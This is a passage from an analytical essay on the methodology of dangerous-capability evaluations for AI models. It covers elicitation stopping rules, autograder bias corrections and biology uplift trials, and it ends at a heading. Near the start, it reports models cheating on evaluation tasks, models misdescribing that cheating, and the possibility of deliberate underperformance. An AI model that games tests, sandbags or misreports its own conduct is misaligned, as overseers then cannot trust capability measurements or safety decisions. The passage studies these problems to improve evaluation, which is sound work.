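The highest figure is not a credible measure of software skill. The lowest could be too low, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend when it judged the model to be below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

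This was an extreme case of a common problem. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the automated monitor that counted the attempts can miss some. Asking the models was no substitute for the monitor, since they described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

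AISI therefore has people review the transcripts (full records of what a model did) for all the capability results it publishes. These reviews can also correct scores that are too low. In an earlier case study, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and errors in how models used their tools.

Giving reviewers discretion also makes it easier to lower a score deliberately. METR's 2024 guidelines treat a markedly lower score after evaluators remove or redo runs as evidence that somebody is gaming the test. Removing GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating lowered its score enormously, but the removal was justified. A developer that wanted a low score could also cite cheating as an excuse to remove runs. Evaluators can limit this by defining cheating before the test and having an outsider apply the definition. They could also register the setups they plan to try, the number of repeats and the scoring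 rule. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance.

### How close must a repeat come?

This view needs no tolerance between weak and strong tests, but it still needs one between a high result and its repeat. Requiring the two to match would be too strict, because the highest score will usually fall on the repeat.

In the example with five equally good setups, suppose evaluators run the winner four more times on fresh tasks and average the results. The average will typically be 4.7 points below the original score, and a drop of up to about 10 points is within the normal range of chance. If the winner first scored 55 and the repeats average 51, the evaluators should use 51. A drop of 15 points would be a reason to look for a leaked question, a bug or a cheat in the first run. The 10-point limit applies only to this amount of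 noise and number of setups.

A single success on a hard task needs a different rule. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task only if it solved the task in at least two independent runs. A model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer in any run has a 23% chance of guessing it at least once in five runs, but only a 2% chance of guessing it twice or more.

The rule also hides real but unreliable abilities. If a model can solve a task one time in five, it has only a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs. An attacker with five attempts would have a 67% chance of at least one success. Near a dangerous capability threshold, it would be safer to read the transcript of a lone success and count it if the model's method was sound.

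### When may evaluators stop?

A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. To release a model that scores 40 against a threshold of 50, the developer also needs reason to believe that more effort would not add 10 points.

One answer is to stop when the score levels off. McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak if the score is rising by less than 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate the rate from the last doubling of the budget:

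growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling is at the limit. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, that is one or two extra successes out of 500. With FrontierMath's 12 problems and 60 runs, a single late success gives a growth rate of 5.5 points, so the score counts as level only if there are no late successes. Even then, a true gain of almost 5 points from the last doubling would be consistent with the data at the 95% level. McFadyen and colleagues present the limit as a descriptive convention, and it would be a weak basis for a release decision on a test this small.

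Some scores don't level off. All ten models that took AISI's cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. METR (2026) notes that a plateau score is not well defined if there is no plateau.

Evaluators could then ask how much a misuser would have to spend to reach the threshold. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points on its cyber tasks. If the model that scores 40 gains 2 points per doubling, it needs five doublings, or 32 times the budget, to reach 50. If a run now costs $10, a run at that budget would cost about $320. A developer worried about organised criminals could hardly stop there, but it could reasonably stop if the projected cost were $10 million. The projection assumes that the trend continues and that prices don't fall.

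When more of one kind of effort stops improving results, another kind may still help. On HealthBench, raising the token budget barely improved results. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten separate attempts, the chance of at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. A stopping rule should therefore cover changes in tools, prompts and the number of attempts as well as tokens.

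Trying to save money can also lead evaluators to stop too early. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls as the budget grows and later rises, and AISI suggests using the lowest point to avoid overspending. That budget is sensible for routine work, but an attacker may value one success at far more than the lowest cost per success.

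How often to repeat a setup is a separate question. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a tool that ends the repeats once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It cut the number of planned runs by 57–97% on public benchmarks, and it requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. But the tool can only make the estimate for a given setup more precise, so a poor setup would still give a low score.

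Under METR's guidelines, evaluators also judge what remains to be fixed. They must first fix every failure that is easy to fix. They may then stop once they have addressed every major type of failure, or the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tests that declaration by trying to beat their score.

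Even a sincere declaration can be wrong. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that researchers have sometimes brought out hidden capabilities long after a model's release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives ordinary reasons why training a model on human demonstrations may not reveal its best performance. For instance, the model might do better with a strategy no human would use. A low score would be even weaker evidence if the model were deliberately underperforming.

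*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumption that their elicitation was adequate, and should halt development if developers can't. It also concedes that developers cannot currently justify many such assumptions well, so applying the proposal strictly could stop safe models. A regulator could instead require a developer to state the largest gain it thinks further elicitation could produce, add that gain to the score, and let an outside team try to exceed the total before release.

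## Can the gap between automated and expert grading be corrected?

Evaluators can subtract a constant bias, such as autograder P's 15 points, and keep a narrow tolerance. But if an autograder scores one model 10 points too high and another 30 points too high, subtracting the average bias can leave a large error, so evaluators need a wide tolerance or new expert grades for each model. According to the second view, evaluators can measure the bias once and correct for it, but according to the third, the next model may not have the same bias.

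### What software maintainers rejected

The most careful test comes from software, where the automated grader is a set of tests, not a language model. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch, which is a change to the project's code, and the tests check whether it solves the problem. In March 2026, METR reported a study in which four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and decided whether they would accept them. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI, and it counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

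The test pass rate was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate (standard error 2.2). But maintainers are noisy graders too. When METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. This reduces the gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). The two gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of attempts and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

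The raw figure better predicts what a maintainer will do with a patch. The adjusted one is better for estimating how many patches are good enough, but it assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 5% of bad patches, the adjusted rate would be 28% and the gap about 29 points. METR's standard error also leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The tests clearly overstate how many patches are acceptable, but the size of the gap is less certain.

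Some of the gap exists because the maintainers rejected many patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, not because the tests were wrong. METR expects that better prompting could fix much of this. An attacker wouldn't care about a project's conventions, so an evaluator of cyber capabilities might count as failures only the patches that don't work.

### Does the gap stay the same?

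METR's data are too imprecise to show whether the gap is growing. METR estimated that the gap grew by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, which gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 20. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The gap between automated and expert grading appears to differ between models. Restricting the sample to leading models removed only GPT-5, leaving four Claude models, and lowered the average gap from 24.2 to 20.6 points. If both averages weight the models equally, GPT-5's own gap was about 39 points. METR found that the quality of GPT-5's code was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. With a gap of that size, a correction based on the four Claude models would have left GPT-5's score about 18 points too high.

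The gap also differed between projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Subtracting the average gap of 24.2 points would have overcorrected scikit-learn by about 6 points and undercorrected pytest by about 19. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so some of the variation may come from how strict each reviewer was.

An earlier and much smaller study also found a gap but adds little about its size. For METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects. It passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 points), but none of the 15 patches that METR reviewed by hand was ready to use. These tasks were harder, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR's own staff reviewed the patches without human patches for comparison, and they counted missing tests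 against the model, whereas the maintainers in 2026 ignored them. Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. If maintainers accepted 39% of such patches, as the 2026 averages imply, they would still reject all four about 14% of the time. METR also estimated that those four needed 26 minutes of repair on average, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours, so they still had some value.

### Language models as graders

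Government institutes in the International Network ran a similar comparison. They gave AI agents tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and both people and two language models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. The models disagreed with the people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report ranges of 15–36% and 23–41% across the languages, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

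The automated judges were more lenient than the human graders in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so making every verdict stricter would have moved the Mandarin results further from the human ones. In a typical disagreement, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. The human graders failed the agent for partly complying, while some automated judges passed it because it had not finished. A lenient grader makes a model look safer in this exercise but more dangerous in a capability test.

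The type of task also matters. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found less disagreement. The rate was 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The two exercises also differed in the models tested, the judges and the harms, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference.

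The disagreement rate only sets an upper limit on the bias, though, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended products were in a catalogue. It made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the overall rate by only 4 points. A judge that disagrees with people on 23% of tasks could have a bias of anywhere from 0 to 23 points.

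An autograder's error can vary widely with the task and the prompt. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, RAND, 2026) compared five ways of building an autograder on four sets of answers that people had already graded. The simplest, a single prompt containing the original rubric, usually worked best. With that prompt, GPT-4.1's average absolute error was 4% of the scale on logs of AI agents ordering DNA, 10% on responses to harmful requests, 12% on biology questions and 13% on student essays. When software optimised the prompt, the error on responses to harmful requests rose from 10% to 47%. A correction calculated for one prompt may therefore be useless once the prompt changes.

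The biology questions came from Persaud and colleagues, and one fairly weak model, Mistral-7B, wrote all 48 answers. An autograder's performance on these answers cannot show whether it would make the same errors on a stronger model's answers. Dev and colleagues urge benchmark developers to validate autograders against experts before using them.

A correction can also fix the average grade while leaving individual grades poor matches for human grades. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small language models score 300 GPT-2 answers from 0 to 100. The nine people agreed almost perfectly. On average, Llama-3-8B scored the answers 23.0 points too high and Qwen2.5-7B 9.5 points too high. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human scores, accounting for about 8% and 12% of the variation, even though the models gave an answer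 the same score three times running in 97.3% and 92.3% of cases. Subtracting each model's average error would correct its average score but leave these correlations unchanged.

The errors even depended on how GPT-2 generated its answers. Llama's average absolute error was 32 points when GPT-2 used its least random setting and 24 points when it used its most random. All three models are small and old, so the size of these errors is weak evidence of how large a current autograder's errors would be. But the results show that a grader's error can change even when the answering model and the questions stay the same.

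### Correcting a pass rate

If evaluators know how often an autograder makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the experts' pass rate from the autograder's. The usual formula comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It uses the autograder's sensitivity, which is the share of answers the experts would pass that it also passes, and its specificity, which is the share of answers the experts would fail that it also fails.

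Let θ be the share of answers that are good and p the share that the autograder passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, p has two parts, the good answers that the autograder passes correctly and the bad ones that it passes by mistake:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives:

p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

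Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an autograder passes 60% of a model's protocol plans, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. Then θ = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. In a set of 1,000 plans, that means about 462 good ones, of which the autograder passes 438, and 538 bad ones, of which it wrongly passes 162. Together these make the 600 passes. (METR's division by 0.68 is the same formula applied to the maintainers, with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1.)

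The correction removes a bias of 14 points here but makes the result less precise. If the 60% comes from 200 plans, its 95% margin of error is about ±7 points. If evaluators estimated the sensitivity from 50 good plans and the specificity from 50 bad ones, the margin for the corrected 46% is about ±15 points. The uncertain specificity contributes about six times as much variance as the uncertain sensitivity, so more expert grades of bad plans would narrow this margin most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide expert grades between the two groups to shorten that interval.

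The formula becomes unreliable when the automated grader is poor or there are very few expert grades. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it is unstable when the denominator is small. If sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.50, the denominator is 0.10, so a 1-point error in the pass rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected rate. In the study of product recommendations, one dataset had only three negative examples for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

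### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Experts grade a random sample of the model's answers, the autograder grades both that sample and a much larger set, and the evaluators combine the results:

estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (autograder's pass rate on the large set − its pass rate on the sample)

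If λ is 1, this amounts to subtracting the autograder's bias on the sample from its score on the large set. If λ is 0, the autograder has no influence. The refined version in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose experts pass 47% of 100 plans, and the autograder passes 62% of the same plans and 60% of another 1,000. With the error rates in the earlier example, the best λ is about 0.61, so the estimated expert pass rate is 47 + 0.61 × (60 − 62), or 45.8%. The margin of error is about ±7.6 points, versus ±10 from the 100 expert grades alone. Matching that margin without the autograder would take about 66 more expert grades.

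### Regression models of grader error

The methods above produce a corrected rate but don't test whether the bias is the same for every model. AISI's researchers have proposed a regression that does. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as the result of several influences at once. For pass/fail grades, the core of the method is:

log-odds of a pass = b₀ + b₁ × grader + b₂ × model + b₃ for each pairing of grader and model

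The variable "grader" is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the expert, so the difference between them is 2 × b₁. For scores from 1 to 10, the regression also estimates where each score begins on an underlying scale of quality. One correction works for every model only if the b₃ terms are the same for all of them, because the autograder's bias is then constant.

The regression can also show whether low agreement is worth correcting. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha between the graders was below zero, but it rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness. The graders had disagreed mostly because some were stricter than others. All the examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large such biases are in practice.

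Dubois and colleagues also mention that evaluators may treat two graders as equivalent if the whole credible interval for the grader coefficient lies between −0.18 and 0.18. The coefficient is half the difference between the graders, so 0.18 would correspond to an autograder that passes about 54% of answers and an expert who passes 46%. This tolerance is a general statistical convention, and an 8- or 9-point difference could be far too large near a capability threshold.

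*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), uses related models for a different problem. It distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. It estimates accuracy on all similar questions with a mixed model, which gives each question its own difficulty and treats the questions as a sample from a larger set. In tests of 22 AI models on three benchmarks, the mixed model measured the uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages did.

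The three benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so grading is a minor concern. On open-ended protocol plans, a mixed model with no term for the grader would count an autograder's leniency as ability and could give a narrow interval around the wrong number. Mixed models can still help evaluators choose which answers experts should grade. NIST's *New Report* describes two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%, but performance varied more between questions on one set than on the other. When performance varies a lot between questions, experts learn more by grading one answer to each of 100 questions than ten answers to each of 10 questions.

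### When a new model changes the errors

All of these corrections can go wrong if evaluators reuse expert grades of older models. The table continues the example in which the autograder had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. One new model writes bad plans that sound more convincing, so specificity falls to 0.50. Another uses valid methods that the rubric's writers did not expect, so sensitivity falls to 0.60.

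| | Experts would pass | Autograder passes | Rogan–Gladen with old error rates | Prediction-powered inference with old expert grades (λ = 1) | Regression with one bias for all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 46% | 60% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| New model with convincing failures | 30% | 64% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| New model with unexpected methods | 60% | 48% | 28% | 34% | 35% |

If stronger safeguards start at a pass rate of 40%, the first new model would get them unnecessarily, and the second would go without them despite needing them. The corrections cause the second error, because the uncorrected 48% was closer to the true rate and above the threshold.

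The three methods all rely on the same outdated grades, so their agreement is no reassurance. Adding the b₃ terms to the regression would not help either, because evaluators can estimate them for a new model only from expert grades of that model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* makes a related distinction between a Rogan–Gladen correction, which evaluators can in principle reuse if they assume that the judge's error rates stay the same, and prediction-powered inference, which is designed to use grades of the model under test. Prediction-powered inference is therefore more expensive but also safer.

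Researchers do apply corrections to new kinds of material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The researchers estimated the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from a sample built around AI reviewers' comments, then also applied the correction to pairs of human comments. They call this "a plausible but untested assumption". A developer makes the same kind of assumption, with more at stake, when it applies last year's correction to this year's model.

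Evaluators who cannot get new grades could still estimate a range for the true pass rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that assumes limits on the judge's errors. In the first example, if the specificity is between 0.50 and 0.80, a pass rate of 60% corresponds to a true rate between 22% and 53%. That range is too wide to clear a model with a threshold of 40%, but it is a more accurate summary of what the old grades support than a single figure of 46%.

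### How many expert grades would reveal a change?

If evaluators already know precisely that the old specificity was 0.70, they need about 45 of the new model's bad plans to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.50, and about 170 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 0.60. They don't know in advance which plans are bad, so if about half are good, experts would have to grade roughly twice as many plans.

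It is cheaper to estimate the new model's pass rate directly and compare it with the old correction. If the autograder passes 600 of 1,000 plans, experts can grade 50 random plans from those 600 and 50 from the 400 it failed. If they confirm 36 of the 50 passes and overturn 3 of the 50 fails, the estimate is:

0.60 × 36/50 + 0.40 × 3/50 = 45.6%

The margin is about ±8 points, and the calculation uses nothing from older models. For the model with convincing failures, the same method would typically give about 30% ± 9. The old correction's 52% lies well outside that range, so the evaluators would know that the errors had changed.

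Correcting the gap requires experts to grade both plans the autograder passed and plans it failed, which AISI's petunia experts did not do. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and even in a random sample of 27 problems, that result would be consistent with tests wrongly rejecting valid patches for up to 19% of problems. If an autograder fails 90% of plans in a dangerous-capability test and experts overturn none of the 50 fails they review, good plans that were wrongly failed could still add about 5 percentage points to the pass rate.

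Collecting a hundred expert grades is practical for a model near a threshold. The nonexperts in RAND's study took about four hours to grade 48 biology answers, so 100 would take them roughly a working day. Specialists reading long plans would need longer, but still much less time than an uplift trial takes. A developer that uses guard bands should include the standard error of the estimate, about 4 points here, in its total uncertainty.

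Collecting more grades won't correct for experts who are too strict. If biologists reject a third of workable plans, as the maintainers rejected about a third of patches that their projects had once accepted, the model will look less capable than it is. Evaluators can check for this, as METR did with patches, by mixing in plans that laboratories have already carried out successfully and counting how many the experts reject.

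## Do written biology tests and laboratory trials measure the same capability?

Evaluators can correct an autograder's scores because experts can grade the same answers. A written biology test and a laboratory trial share no answers, so if a model helps people with one but not the other, evaluators first have to find out whether the two measure the same capability.

In February 2026, two research groups each published an uplift trial that gave novices AI models of the same generation. One trial found a large benefit on written tasks, while the other found no clear benefit in a laboratory.

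### Three uplift trials

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial, which they report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks. Together, the tasks model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

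The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task. The AI group had the higher rate on four of the five.

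| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (a warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025). This second result is weaker evidence because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks.

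The written-task study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks. It reports that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without, but this figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is between three and four times as high. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts without AI.

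In a smaller laboratory study from December 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. After two attempts, four of the five people with AI and three of the five without it had finished. Tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. Because seven people finished, the groups could not tie, so the AI group had a one-in-two chance of being ahead even if AI made no difference.

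| | Laboratory trial | Written-task study | Los Alamos pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 10 from non-science fields, 47 with science backgrounds | 10 employees with no laboratory experience |
| Comparison | Two random groups | The 10 alternated between AI and no AI; each of the 47 had one or the other | Two random groups |
| AI models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Mostly the same generation | ChatGPT o1 |
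| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Two attempts of about three days |
| Scoring | Laboratory measurements against pass marks | Mostly answer keys and rubrics | Bacterial growth, then a test for the protein |
| Expert help | None | None | Yes, when participants were stuck |

The scoring rules affect the comparison. Many written questions required participants to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, so a nearly correct answer scored zero. In the laboratory trial, a participant who completed two core tasks and almost completed the third also counted as a failure. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original value after the trial, but before they knew which group each participant had been in.

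### What the laboratory trial can exclude

The P value doesn't show which effects are still possible, but a confidence interval does. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

The difference is −1.4 points, so the 95% interval is −1.4 ± 7.5, or about −9 to 6 points. This formula is slightly inaccurate when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues used a more suitable one and got −9.9 to 6.9.

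The trial therefore rules out the effect it was designed to detect, an increase of 21.6 points. But it doesn't rule out that AI doubles novices' completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, or lowers it considerably. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

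The interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. How large a benefit the upper end allows depends on the true completion rate without AI, which is uncertain. A ratio of 2.62 would raise a rate of 6.6% to 17%, an increase of more than 10 points, but it would raise a rate of 4% by only 6.5 points.

The trial also fails an equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 points, because the 90% interval runs from about −8.3 to 5.4. Only the upper end matters for a safety decision, and evaluators can be 95% confident that these models added less than 5.4 points for people like these participants. If AI makes no difference and 6% of each group finish, evaluators would need about 775 people in each group, ten times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of showing that the increase was below 3 points.

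### Is the gap between the studies just chance?

If AI had multiplied the odds of success in the laboratory by 4.16, as it did in the written tasks, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%. About 17 people in the AI group would have finished, instead of four.

A fairer comparison also allows for the uncertainty in the written result and in the internet-only group. The laboratory odds ratio is 0.78, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, its standard error is 0.69, and that of the written result is 0.24:

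z = (ln 4.16 − ln 0.78) / √(0.24² + 0.69²) = 2.3

Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. This estimate is rough because few people finished in the laboratory and the written study relied on only ten people for most of its benchmarks. Even so, the small size of the laboratory trial probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The age of the models doesn't either, since both studies used mostly the same generation.

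But a significant gap between two odds ratios doesn't show that either study is wrong. In their September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written and laboratory studies.

### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results before they were known. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

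| Median forecast of the completion rate | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Allowing for chance, the true completion rate could be between 2.8% and 14.5% for the internet-only group and between 2.0% and 12.6% for the AI group. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group was within its range, but all three forecasts for the AI group were too high. The virologists also greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI.

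Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and each other's predictions. They had estimated the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Afterwards, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change makes sense, since the trial ruled out a large benefit from 2025 models but provided little evidence about a moderate one, or about later models.

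The forecasters also predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the rate without AI stayed near 6.6%, a trial of the same size would probably be too small to detect even the increase predicted for 2030.

### Twenty novices and the Beam model

Developers have started to use much smaller trials in release decisions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one for Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. An expert scored the plans against a rubric, but nobody carried them out.

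The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI sees "a slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam, but acknowledges that the sample is small and the result not statistically significant. It concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

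The trial does not support that conclusion, because it had no group without AI. The sample is also too small to rule out occasional success. Even if none of the ten Beam users wrote a useful plan, the true success rate could be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten would fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). The score of 56 may be an outlier, but a model that gives one novice in ten substantial help could still be dangerous.

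Reflection AI also asks whether releasing Beam adds to the risk from models already available. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 does suit that question, but the trial can't settle it either, because the difference of 6.2 points has a standard error of about 5.6 and only three people scored above zero.

The report also complicates the contrast between written and laboratory tests, because two written tests gave very different results. Beam scored 61% on a multiple-choice test about work with human pathogens, the highest of 13 models and well above the 31% that Reflection AI gives as a reference for human experts. Yet nine of Beam's ten users scored zero on the written plan. In the multiple-choice test, the model answered questions written by experts, but for the plan, novices had to work out what to ask it.

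### Do the written tests overstate the danger?

Expert-written questions may make a model look more useful to novices than it is, because the questions already contain the technical terms and relevant facts that a novice in a laboratory has to find. Hong and colleagues also point out that novices may not recognise a wrong answer.

The cloning task supports this explanation. People with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The AI group had no advantage there because the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, which is a problem of information rather than manual skill.

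Zhang and colleagues found a similar result on a long virology design task, arguably the closest of their tasks to the laboratory workflow. Novices with AI scored 53.4%, while those without it scored 58.2%. However, everyone received the key scientific paper, which may have removed much of AI's advantage. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help.

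Novices also do not get full use of a model's ability. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. A high benchmark score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with a model, even before any laboratory work begins.

### Was the trial too small, or its models too old?

The AI group was ahead of the other group at 21 of the 22 steps in the four main tasks. This is suggestive, but the steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit or none.

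A laboratory result from mid-2025 may not hold for today's AI. Chan and colleagues cite two earlier studies of written tasks, by OpenAI and RAND, that found no significant benefit from AI. Zhang and colleagues then found a large benefit with newer models, though on different tasks. Chan and colleagues also mention a later analysis that argues critics overstate the barrier of hands-on skill.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, writes for METR that trials could underestimate real-world capability because many people are slow to learn how to use AI. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But in cell culture, people who used AI more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful, so more use alone might not have helped.

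### Are knowledge and hands-on skill separate?

People learn much of laboratory work by watching and practising. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, a model with vision and speech gave people instructions to press red buttons on equipment that had none. A model can pass a written test without dealing with a particular machine.

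But the laboratory results fit poorly with the simplest version of this explanation, that AI supplies knowledge and doesn't help with practical skill. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. People with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average. The final results for cloning, which required more analysis of written information, showed no sign of a benefit. This contrast is uncertain because few people completed the cloning task.

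The boundary between written and laboratory ability may also move, because written ability matters more for a user who can give the physical work to a machine. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which AI-written programs successfully directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA.

### Experiments that could tell these explanations apart

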